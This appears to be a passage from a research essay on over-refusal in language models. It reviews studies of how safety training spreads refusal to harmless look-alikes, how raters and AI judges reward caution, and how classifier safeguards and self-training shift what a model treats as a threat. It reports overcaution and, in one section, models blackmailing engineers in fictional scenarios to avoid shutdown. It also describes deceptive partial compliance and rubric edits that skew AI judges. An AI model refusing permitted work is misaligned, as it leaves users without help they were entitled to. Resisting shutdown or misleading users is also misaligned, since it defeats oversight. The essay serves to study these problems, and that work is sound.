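K is high when training on the two requests would change the model's parameters in similar directions. Suppose K is 0.8, on a scale where a request's similarity to itself is 1. Training the model to refuse the harmful request then increases its tendency to refuse the harmless one about 80% as much as training it to refuse the harmless one directly would.

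The researchers compared 25 harmful requests, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary requests. Similarity between the harmful requests and the look-alikes started high and stayed high throughout fine-tuning. The training spread refusal to the look-alikes without teaching the model to distinguish them from harmful requests.

While fine-tuning a small version of Qwen, Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability it gave to a list of stock refusals. This probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases even for an ordinary request to describe how a hurricane forms. The figure comes from one prompt in one run, but a later comparison using 300 ordinary prompts also showed a sharp rise.

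The researchers had the model give its most probable answer, so with a 10% probability of refusal it would still have described the hurricane, rather than refusing one time in ten. This is like the guardian's score rising without crossing the threshold. An overseer who checked only whether the guardian acted on the cases in a reference set would miss such a change, so it would be better to record the scores as well.

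*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plots Llama 2's vectors for harmful requests and harmless look-alikes at successive layers. The two groups are visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but increasingly overlap in deeper layers. The model may represent the difference partway through, then lose it or not use it later. This evidence is only suggestive, because a two-dimensional plot of vectors with thousands of dimensions can hide a real separation.

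Chen and colleagues also found that harmful examples all push the parameters in much the same direction, which they attribute partly to how repetitive refusals are. Harmless examples push in many different directions, so their effects don't add up in the same way.

### The wording of the refusal

If repetition is part of the problem, changing how the training examples refuse should help. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, divided the typical refusal into a statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that") and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned several models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety answers. These are the results for a version of Llama 3.1:

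| Safety answers in the training data | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful AdvBench requests answered | Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement, then rationale | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Statement only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| One of 15 different statements, then rationale | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
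| Rationale that names the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale did nearly as much damage as an apology, even though the phrase has nothing to do with danger. A fixed opening seems to let the model decide from a few superficial features before it has explained anything. A rationale ties the refusal to the content of the request, especially when it mentions what the user asked for, such as counterfeiting. Rationales had a small drawback, since the share of harmful requests answered rose by a few percentage points in some tests.

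Kim and Kim also tried to show that the statement attaches refusal to particular words. They trained five more versions, each with the statement added only when the request contained one chosen word. The version that used it for "shoot" answered 72% of harmless requests containing that word, down from 88% with rationales alone. For "money", the rate fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in each of the four versions that paired the statement with a different word, so most of the drop did not come from pairing it with "money". For "kill", the rate fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three requests out of 50. The evidence for a link to individual words is therefore weaker than the evidence against stock refusals in general.

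### How closely safety and over-refusal go together

Cui and colleagues ranked 32 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, by the share of harmful prompts they refused and by the share of hard harmless ones. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.89, which later papers often cite as the link between how safe a model is and how much it over-refuses. Anthropic's Claude models were the safest and refused the most harmless prompts, while Mistral's models accepted most prompts of both kinds.

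Both measures are refusal rates, so a model that is generally readier to refuse ranks higher on both. If all 32 models gave requests the same scores and differed only in their thresholds for refusing, any model that refused more harmful prompts would also refuse more harmless ones, and the correlation would be close to 1. The correlation of 0.89 suggests that the models differed a good deal in their thresholds and less in how well they told harmful prompts from harmless ones.

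The hard prompts may also have inflated the figure. Cui and colleagues' estimates imply that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the models' vote are harmful. In a collection of 80,000, that would be about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Selecting prompts that several models refuse would tend to pick out these harmful ones, and a model that rightly refused them would be marked down for over-refusal.

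Al Hasan and Biswas reached a very different result in May 2026. They audited 21 models whose parameters anyone can download, and counted a model as unsafe only when its answer to a harmful prompt was itself harmful. A trade-off would give a negative correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving harmful answers. On OR-Bench the correlation was −0.032, practically zero, and they conclude that the two failures are effectively independent.

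That conclusion is too strong, because a single model obscures much of the pattern. Airavata, a model from India, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Recalculating the correlation from the audit's figures without Airavata gives about −0.40. A rank correlation across all 21 models, the method Cui and colleagues used on theirs, is about −0.31. With so few models, both results could be due to chance, but they are consistent with a moderate trade-off. The measurement of harm is also shaky, because the audit's two AI judges agreed much less about harmful answers (a correlation of 0.36) than about which harmless prompts a model had refused (0.99).

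The audit shows that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to slightly more of the harmful ones, 0.30%. Moving a threshold can't lower both error rates at once, so Qwen must have been better at telling the prompts apart. A guardian can therefore sometimes miss fewer threats without raising more false alarms.

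### Narrowing the category again

The most direct remedy is to show the model harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues used their cleaned-up requests as examples of what to answer, and just 248 of them worked better than about 22,000 general harmless examples. The fine-tuned Llama 3 refused 21% of a set of everyday requests instead of 57%, and 1% of school maths problems instead of 96%. But the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on one test rose from 1.4% to 8%. This model also still refused more harmless requests than it had before safety training, when it refused 5% of the everyday requests and none of the maths problems, although the researchers write that their method brings refusals below that earlier level.

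The model with general examples refused nearly all the maths problems, which is odd because they contain few of the cues that the researchers describe. It may have learned to refuse any request that didn't resemble its examples of requests to answer. In that case, refusal triggers are only part of the explanation.

Lu and colleagues added a stage of contrastive training before the safety training that pushed apart the model's internal vectors for harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes. A mid-sized Qwen model then answered 71% of the OR-Bench prompts instead of 34%, while its safety score hardly changed (0.94 instead of 0.95). Adding the look-alikes to the safety training as ordinary examples raised the share answered only to 53%. However, an AI judge preferred the contrastively trained model's answers to the standard model's only 46% of the time.

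Chen and colleagues had more success with ordinary examples when they fine-tuned a version of Llama 2. After training on 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes with helpful answers, the model answered 66% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, up from 26%. With their full method, which also separates the vectors and removes the part of each look-alike's training signal that overlaps with refusal, it answered 77%. On one of Google's Gemma models, however, the ordinary examples lowered the figure from 62% to 58%, while the full method raised it to 70%. Safety scores on both models stayed about the same or improved.

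The equivalent for a guardian would be training on near misses. The freezer failure, labelled "file a report", would appear next to a case in which a virus did escape. Thousands of uneventful days at the same laboratory would probably teach the guardian much less about how to distinguish threats from lesser problems.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, worked with a small model that reasons before it answers. They found that existing models rarely considered a harmful reading of a request as they reasoned, and that their reasoning often just confirmed a decision to refuse. They therefore rewarded the model for exploring the harmful reading as it reasoned and, separately, for ending with a safe answer. Its combined score for safety and compliance was 0.930, compared with 0.892 when they rewarded only the final answer. The gain is modest and the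 scoring is lenient. The score is a quadratic mean, so a model that refused everything would still get 0.71.

Training on reasons also helps. In Kim and Kim's experiment, replacing the standard refusal with a rationale that named the requested act raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 80%. The researchers used different models and tests, so it is hard to say which remedy works best.

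All of these remedies were tested on models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Bigger and newer models can still refuse too much. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report that 2026 models refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round unjust or otherwise indefensible rules.

### When training spreads too little

Safety training can spread refusal to harmless requests, such as those about balloons, but it often doesn't spread good behaviour as widely. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) followed up an earlier Anthropic study in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, training a model on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail in the test but didn't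 reduce misconduct in separate audits that the training hadn't covered.

Teaching reasons seems to have worked better here too. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in the fictional scenarios fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being threatened with shutdown.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes another case in which the effects of training failed to spread. Researchers trained a model on documents about misaligned AI during midtraining, the stage between a model's initial training on huge amounts of text and its later training as an assistant. The model then behaved worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once they trained it to reason. In more realistic tests of chat and of tasks that the model carried out as an agent,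 models trained on documents about well-behaved AI and models trained on documents about misaligned AI got similar scores.

These results are compatible with the findings on over-refusal. A model can learn to refuse when it sees a few particular words, but to avoid blackmailing anyone it has to recognise a situation that may look different each time. Behaviour learned in training may spread easily between cases that look alike but poorly between cases that are alike only in meaning. The learned category would then be too wide in some places and too narrow in others, as Airavata's results suggest.

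A guardian could both overreact to harmless events and miss real threats. If its training examples of catastrophe mostly involved viruses and freezers, it might seal a veterinary clinic over a broken refrigerator and ignore a new kind of weapon that nobody had described in those terms. A reference set of harmless look-alikes would expose only the first mistake. To expose the second, the set would also need real threats that look nothing like the training examples.

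## Whether feedback on AI systems rewards caution

Developers keep adjusting a model after it has learned to refuse. They collect judgments of its answers from paid raters, users or other models, and train it to give more of the answers that the judges preferred. Feedback that favours caution would tend to widen the category of requests that the model treats as threats. The evidence suggests that one early group of paid raters did favour caution, but users mostly favour less cautious answers. The users' preference may be surprising, since a harmful answer can cause a scandal and an unnecessary refusal only annoys somebody.

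### Raters who chose the evasive answer

The best-known case of feedback rewarding caution comes from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers' company, Anthropic, had trained an earlier assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, paid raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to give answers that the second model scores highly. This earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and once it had met an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. The researchers traced this to the raters, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

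Feedback can reward caution even if the raters aren't timid. Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For harmlessness, raters tried to provoke the assistant and then picked the less harmful of two replies. Bai and colleagues point out that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" is harmless. A rater who follows the instructions will often have to prefer that answer.

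Anthropic then had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers according to about ten written principles, and replaced human judgments of harm with AI judgments based on such principles. People still judged helpfulness. The aim was an assistant that explains its objections instead of dodging the subject. When raters tested the new models, the researchers told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Bai and colleagues say this instruction kept the older assistant trained for harmlessness from beating a purely helpful one by a wider margin on harmlessness. Its lead evidently depended in part on what the raters were told to prefer.

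These results are still good evidence that asking raters only about harm can reward caution. But they are four years old, and companies now advertise lower rates of false refusal, so the results are poor evidence of what raters reward in 2026.

### Users who dislike being refused

On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a trained classifier to find the refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as a statement that the request could cause harm, won 8% of the time, lost 51% and tied 41%. The ties may be so common because the other model had often refused too.

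Users seem to mind ethical refusals more than technical ones, in which the model says it lacks the data or ability to answer. Once Pasch accounted for the other model's behaviour and the length of the answers, an ethical refusal lowered a model's chance of winning by 32 percentage points, and a technical refusal lowered it by 20.

The votes don't distinguish between good and bad refusals. Someone who wanted a phishing email and someone who wanted to kill a Python process could both have voted against the model that refused. Training on such votes would narrow the category of threat, including where it ought to stay wide.

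A vote is also an easy way to show annoyance. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead measured whether people continued the conversation. Comparing refused users with others would be misleading, because people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. Kireyev's solution relies on the randomness in how language models choose their words, which makes a model sometimes refuse and sometimes answer the same request. In one matched pair, two people used identical words to ask for a violent, gangster-style speech. One got a refusal and left, and the other got the speech and wrote again.

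Kireyev gave every opening request a vector representing its content and a score for its risk, then compared refused and answered conversations that were similar on both. The adjustment matters a lot for some models. For Koala-13B, an early open model, the share of users who wrote again differed between refused and answered conversations by 21 percentage points before the adjustment and by 3 after it.

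The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a collection of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the share of users who wrote again by 3 to 17 points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of these six, GPT-3.5 Turbo among users who made many risky requests, the estimate was an increase of 8 points, but it was very uncertain. Most users in that group who wrote again after a refusal were retrying or escalating the refused request.

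The design can still fail if some feature of a request that the vector misses affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user stays. Such a feature would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn six of the 13 estimates, but a weaker one could overturn the other seven. Llama-2-13B, at the strict end, refused 68% of the risky requests, which left too few answered ones for a precise comparison.

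The conversations were all in English, from sites that attract enthusiasts and testers, and most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Among three versions of GPT-4, the loss shrank from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version. For the newer GPT-4.1 mini, it was practically zero. Perhaps later models refuse more tactfully or choose more sensibly what to refuse, but the users may also have changed. Leaving is also an ambiguous signal, because people leave when they have what they came for.

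How a model refuses makes a large difference to users' ratings. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 Americans played users with either innocent or malicious motives and rated 3,840 replies. They liked full answers best, whatever their assigned motive. Among the alternatives, they preferred partial compliance, in which the reply gives general information but leaves out anything usable and doesn't disclose the omission. This had less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal. A developer who trained on such ratings might therefore get a model that still treats the same requests as dangerous but makes this harder for users to notice.

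### AI judges are easier on refusals

Developers increasingly use AI judges instead of people, for training as well as testing. Pasch had two such judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, compare the Chatbot Arena answers. Ethical refusals won 31% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o and 27% of those judged by Llama 3, compared with 8% when users judged. The gap is partly due to the AI judges declaring far fewer ties. The table shows how often each type of answer won when ties are excluded, calculated from Pasch's figures.

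| Judge | Ordinary answers | Ethical refusals | Technical refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 52% | 14% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 32% | 27% |

The AI judges and the users nearly agree about technical refusals, but the gap between them on ethical refusals remains large. This counts against the explanation that AI judges are more forgiving because they never needed the answer, since that would apply to technical refusals too. Pasch suspects that safety training has taught the judges to value ethical refusals, but he had no access to their training and couldn't test this.

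Even so, both judges preferred the other answer to an ethical refusal most of the time. Used alone, they would on average still train a model to refuse less. Their leniency matters more when developers combine them with another source of feedback. A common way to turn choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the difference between two answers' scores at:

score difference = ln(wins / losses)

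By this formula, an ethical refusal scores about 1.8 points below its typical opponent with users, but only 0.5 below with GPT-4o. If a separate safety grader adds one point to every refusal, the refusal is still 0.8 points behind with the users' scores. With GPT-4o's scores, it is 0.5 points ahead, so training would favour refusing. The same safety bonus can therefore widen the category or leave it unchanged, depending on whether users or GPT-4o grade the rest of the answer.

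Averages also hide differences between requests. If GPT-4o preferred the refusal 66% of the time for half the requests and 10% for the other half, its average would still be 38%, but training would increase refusals for the first half. Whether that is a mistake depends on how many of those requests are harmless, which Pasch's data don't show.

AI judges also differ in how much they reward caution. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and five reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. When the user's motive was malicious, several gave their highest scores to flat refusals. But on a set of requests that looked harmful, two of the reward models preferred full answers regardless of motive. Partial compliance, the kind of refusal that people liked best, often ranked last. A developer could make a model more or less cautious by choosing a different reward model.

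### What deployed systems did

If feedback steadily rewarded caution, newer versions of commercial models should refuse more often. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared older and newer models from four families and found substantially fewer refusals in the newer GPT and Claude models, slightly fewer in Pixtral and more in Qwen. Refusals can also disappear where they seem justified. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), two models refused to rate the reliability of a pseudo-scientific claim about the "genetic integrity" of human groups, but both refusals eroded in the next release.

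*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) also followed models between releases. Its system, AI Watchman, asks models every two weeks to repeat 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues. The researchers fixed the version of each page, so the collection works as a reference set, although its labels rest only on the assumption that a model should be willing to repeat an encyclopedia article. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2%, with GPT-5 refusing less on almost all topics. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less.

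Much of this fall may have little to do with danger. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the page, compared with 5% of GPT-5's. If those shares apply to the overall rates, GPT-4.1 refused about 1.2% of the pages for other stated reasons and GPT-5 about 1.1%. The stated reasons aren't reliable, though, since GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages longer than one it had refused as too long. GPT-5 also gave more replies than GPT-4.1 that seemed cooperative but didn't repeat the text, and the audit didn't count these as refusals.

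The audit also found sudden rises in refusal rates that OpenAI had not announced. In late August 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20% because of refusals on two pages, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% shortly afterwards. Texas was passing a law on abortion pills that week, but Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

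Because models answer partly at random, the researchers repeated some requests to GPT-4.1 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular audit. These results show that the later refusals were not due to chance, but not how often the model would have refused before September, because nobody had repeated the requests then. A model that refuses 75% of the time will still comply in one run out of four, so a good reference set for such systems needs repeated runs from the start.

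A clearer case of widening appeared in 2026. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The harmless version concerned an ordinary human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous germ such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a toxin or one of the most tightly regulated germs. They tested 19 models in May 2026, including three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. These are the shares of requests that the Opus models refused:

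| Model | Harmless | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |

Opus 4.7 refused 23 tasks that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of these were harmless. No task changed in the other direction. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the change did not improve detection of harmful requests. Their test could hardly have shown an improvement, because the earlier versions already refused every dual-use task and all 15 requests in a separate, plainly harmful set. A stricter system might still catch more disguised harmful requests.

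It is also unclear whether feedback caused the change. Nearly all of the Claude refusals had the same stated reason, which suggests they came from a filter around the model, and Anthropic may have made that filter stricter on purpose. Other companies set different limits. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer of the harmless tasks. One of them, Grok 4.20, refused 82% of the dual-use tasks, so a model can refuse most dual-use tasks without refusing most harmless ones.

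### A filter under pressure from both sides

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is an unusually well-documented public case of pressure on a safeguard against catastrophe. Separate classifiers screen for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than at any earlier launch.

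The first strong pressure toward caution followed a case the safeguards had missed. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities, and on 12 June the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and considered the case borderline, but it still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time and also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

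By contrast, Anthropic loosened its safeguards for biology. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company later rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained it and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In tests, the system diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

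So the same company widened one category after a publicised miss and narrowed another after many false alarms. The first change took less than three weeks from the government's order and the second about two months from the launch, though these speeds aren't closely comparable because the technical problems were different. User complaints also had some influence. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make a previously hidden set of restrictions on AI development visible, and apologised for the balance it had struck. But it warned that users might see more false alarms as it adapted the classifiers to new threats.

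A proper false-alarm rate for these safeguards is hard to find. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes Anthropic as saying that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions, but that figure includes correct alarms, and the statement leaves out how many sessions were harmless. Tests on harmless material give a better idea. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93% to 56%. If blocked questions counted as wrong, the safeguards stopped about two in five. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports that the later Fable 5.1 never refused a request containing forty digits in compact form, but refused 44% of the time when the same digits had spaces between them. The refusals did not recur in checks that November.

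Neither test estimates the rate in ordinary use, where most people don't ask about graduate-level science or strings of digits. A high rate could still be defensible under the cost rule, because Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to a weaker model, so a false alarm does less harm than an outright refusal would.

### Graders whose standards move

Graders' own standards can also change as they grade. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine professionals who build software with language models as they graded a model's output, and called it criteria drift. The task was unrelated to safety. The model had to pick out well-known people, places and organisations from tweets, and the professionals had to decide what counted as a bad answer.

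Five of the nine people wanted to add criteria when they saw unexpected kinds of bad answer, which resembles horizontal widening. The same five also reinterpreted existing criteria to suit what the model was doing. Two people at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to accept answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. NASA loosened its standard in a similar way when O-rings kept coming back damaged from successful flights.

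Criteria drift therefore has no built-in direction, and some of it is learning. One participant said of such standards that "it's hard to know until you see it". Another twice gave failing grades to answers that seemed acceptable, just to stay consistent with earlier grades, which shows that consistency can preserve a mistake. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to show whether the standards would have settled, though the researchers doubt they ever fully would.

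Editing the written instructions for an AI judge can also cause drift. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) shows that such edits can shift the judge's preferences in other areas without changing its agreement with a standard test. It also shows that models trained on the judge's verdicts pick up the shift. A guardian's developers could therefore refine the definition of a catastrophe, confirm that the judge still handled the reference set correctly, and miss a change in cases the set didn't cover.

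### From chat users to a guardian's overseers

Of these sources, ordinary users push most consistently towards a narrower category of threat. Raters push towards a wider one if they have to judge only harm, and so do authorities reacting to a missed threat. AI judges mostly weaken the users' push, and criteria drift can widen or narrow the category.

Users have influence in consumer chat because the person who suffers from a false alarm is also the one who votes, complains or cancels a subscription. A guardian's false alarms would hurt the laboratories it sealed, but its overseers would grade it. Users' dislike of refusals therefore suggests something about how the laboratories would feel, but very little about how the overseers would. The government officials who dealt with Fable 5 are more like the overseers, since they were responsible for preventing harm and didn't need the model's help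 with their coding. But one episode can't establish how such people usually behave.

The raters of 2022 may be the more useful comparison, because designers can control how the raters' task is worded. Suppose overseers compare two responses to the freezer failure, which has a 0.1% chance of ending in catastrophe. In one, the guardian seals the building, and in the other, it files a report. If the overseers must choose the response less likely to allow a catastrophe, they will choose sealing the building, and they would do the same for almost every incident. Anthropic's later instruction, to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, wouldn't help here if the overseers applied it strictly, because the two responses aren't equally safe.

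The overseers would have to weigh the two errors against each other, as the cost rule does. With the guardian's threshold at 1%, filing the report is clearly the better response. Letting the laboratories grade the guardian instead would replace one bias with another, because people also object when someone rightly stops them. Their evidence of how much a closure harmed them would still be valuable, because the overseers need to estimate the harm of a false alarm before they can apply the rule.

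## What retraining on new text and on a model's own judgments does

Retraining can change a model through the material it learns from, as well as through feedback that rewards some answers over others. Developers train new models partly on recent human writing, so if people have come to use "trauma" or "threat" more broadly, a new model may learn the broader meaning. Human concept creep would then be a cause of drift in machines as well as an analogy for it. Developers also train models on labels and answers from earlier models, which could shift a model's categories even if human usage stayed the same.

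### What newer writing passes on

Suppose 10% of news reports about laboratory freezer failures used to call them near-catastrophes, and 40% now do. If a model were trained on equal numbers of old and new reports, 25% of them would use the label. The model's category would lag behind the writers' and stop widening soon after theirs did. If writers became stricter, the model's category would eventually narrow too.

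Direct evidence of this kind of inheritance is hard to find, and the nearest research concerns hate speech. *HALTT* (2026), which presents a lexicon of hateful language covering more than a century, cites studies in which classifiers did much worse on texts written long before or after their training data. *Hatevolution* (2025) tested language models on texts from 2017 to 2022 and found that, as the texts got more recent, most models became worse at detecting hateful ones and better at recognising the rest. New insults that fell outside the models' learned category could explain this, but so could a smaller share of hateful texts in the later data, because the scores depend partly on how common each kind of text is. Measuring inheritance would also require running models from different years on the same texts, whereas this study ran the same models on texts from different years.

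Models for such a test now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) lists several that were trained only on text written before a cut-off between 1875 and 1930. The largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on English books, newspapers, patents and court decisions from before 1930. The basic version of Talkie needs 41% more bits to encode each byte of text from after its cut-off than from before it, so the period matters. Some of that difference must come from new subjects rather than changes in what words mean.

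Researchers could compare Talkie with a modern model by giving both McGrath and Haslam's 40 stories about possible cases of bullying, trauma and other harms. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that prompting doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, so asking a modern model to answer as if it were 1930 would be a poor substitute for using Talkie. Differences in the two models' size and conversational training could also affect their answers. The comparison couldn't date the widening that Haslam describes, because most of it happened long after 1930.

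A model might also learn a cruder category than the writers have. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, trained a small model on simple stories with added invented facts, such as that "pezzdens" are fast. When the text only repeated the general rule, the model became worse at adjusting to context, such as a detail that would make a particular pezzden slow. A mixture of rules, examples and exceptions worked better. If many writers repeat that exclusion is bullying and few discuss the exceptions, a model might apply the rule to a child who missed one birthday party. This is a guess, because the study didn't cover words for harm or changes over time.

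### Where a chain of learners ends up

When a model learns from another model's labels, researchers can treat the two as links in a chain. Psychologists call this iterated learning: each learner forms a view from examples that the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such chains lead if every learner follows Bayes' rule:

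P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as "freezer failures count as threats", and d is the set of examples. P(h) is the prior, the probability the learner gives h before seeing any examples. Griffiths and Kalish suggest treating it as a measure of how much evidence the learner would need to adopt h. The prior reflects anything that makes a hypothesis easy or hard to learn, including data from other sources.

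In a simple model, each guardian in a series has either a narrow category that excludes freezer failures or a wide one that includes them. Each guardian labels one freezer failure for its successor, and the label matches the guardian's own category 90% of the time. The successor starts with a 70% prior on the wide category, updates on that label, and picks a category at random according to the updated probabilities.

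A narrow guardian then has a 28% chance of a wide successor, and a wide guardian has a 12% chance of a narrow one. In the long run, the share of wide guardians is:

0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.70

The chain converges on the prior because the prior influences every generation, while the first guardian's labels directly influence only its successor. If the first guardian is narrow, the chance that a later one is wide rises to 28% after one generation and about 65% after five, then levels off at 70%. If the first guardian is wide, the chance falls to the same 70%. Passing on more labels in each generation slows the change but doesn't affect where it ends.

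If the prior for the wide category were 30%, the same chain would end up with the narrow category 70% of the time, so this result does not show a tendency toward caution.

The result changes if each learner always adopts the most likely hypothesis. With a 70% prior, one label outweighs the bias, so each guardian follows the label it sees. Half of the guardians are wide in the long run, so the bias has no lasting effect. With a 95% prior, even a "harmless" label can't outweigh the bias, and every guardian after the first is wide.

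People behave roughly as the theory predicts. In Kalish (2007), people learned mathematical functions through such chains, which converged on the participants' shared biases. Neural networks fit the theory less well because they are far from ideal Bayesian learners, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions.

Much of what acts as a language model's prior comes from the human writing it was originally trained on. A chain of models that learn from one another's labels might therefore drift back towards the category in that writing, even if developers had taught the first model a different one. This assumes that no other information enters the chain. If each guardian also learned which freezer failures had released a virus, that would counteract the prior's influence, although a guardian that seals every laboratory would learn little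 of this.

### Labels a model gives itself

In self-training, a model labels new cases and its successor learns from those labels as if they were correct. Whether this reinforces early errors depends heavily on how the model turns its probabilities into labels.

Suppose a model gives a certain type of freezer failure a 55% chance of being a threat. If it labels 100 such failures at random according to that probability, about 55 get the label "threat", and a model trained on those labels will learn a figure close to 55%. If it always chooses the more likely label, all 100 get "threat", and the next model learns that such failures are always threats. One round of retraining has turned a slight leaning into a firm rule, and would do so even if the leaning was a mistake. If the first figure had been 45%, the next model would have learned that such failures are never threats.

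Self-training can also narrow a category by eliminating rare cases. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trained two language models on their own writing for ten generations. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages written by the current model. Rare forms disappeared before common ones. A guardian trained this way might first stop recognizing unusual threats, and its overseers would be least likely to notice those losses.

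Some changes reversed over successive generations. Guo and colleagues measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 in the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped checking after the third generation would have wrongly expected the score to keep rising.

The researchers also tried discarding 30% of the passages in each generation. The score held up only when a separate model chose which passages to keep, based on how useful they were for tasks such as answering questions and summarising. Discarding passages at random did not sustain the score, so the independent standard seems to have made the difference.

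### Definitions that grow longer

Models could pass on a written definition of "catastrophe" instead of labels, and revise it whenever one of them found a case that the definition misclassified. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tested this procedure on 20 ordinary concepts, including friend, game, expert, lying and cheating. A philosopher wrote a simple first definition of each concept. One copy of a model then proposed a counterexample, and another repaired the definition. This process repeated for 50 rounds with a mixture of three models, or for ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.5 alone.

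Over the 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95. Its accuracy, as rated by Opus, rose for two rounds and then levelled off. The share of counterexamples that Opus accepted as valid fell from 48% to 9%, so in the later rounds the models were mostly repairing faults that didn't exist. Even these acceptance rates are probably too high, because on a sample of 60 counterexamples, Opus accepted 60%, while five human judges with training in philosophy accepted 32% on average. Letting the models see all the earlier counterexamples and repairs made little difference.

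Drucker and Mahowald report no overall widening or narrowing. They distinguished counterexamples that showed a definition was too broad from those that showed it was too narrow, but they don't say which kind was more common. The length of a definition doesn't show whether it has widened or narrowed either, since adding "or nearly causes" to a definition of catastrophe widens it, while adding "and that local staff cannot contain" narrows it.

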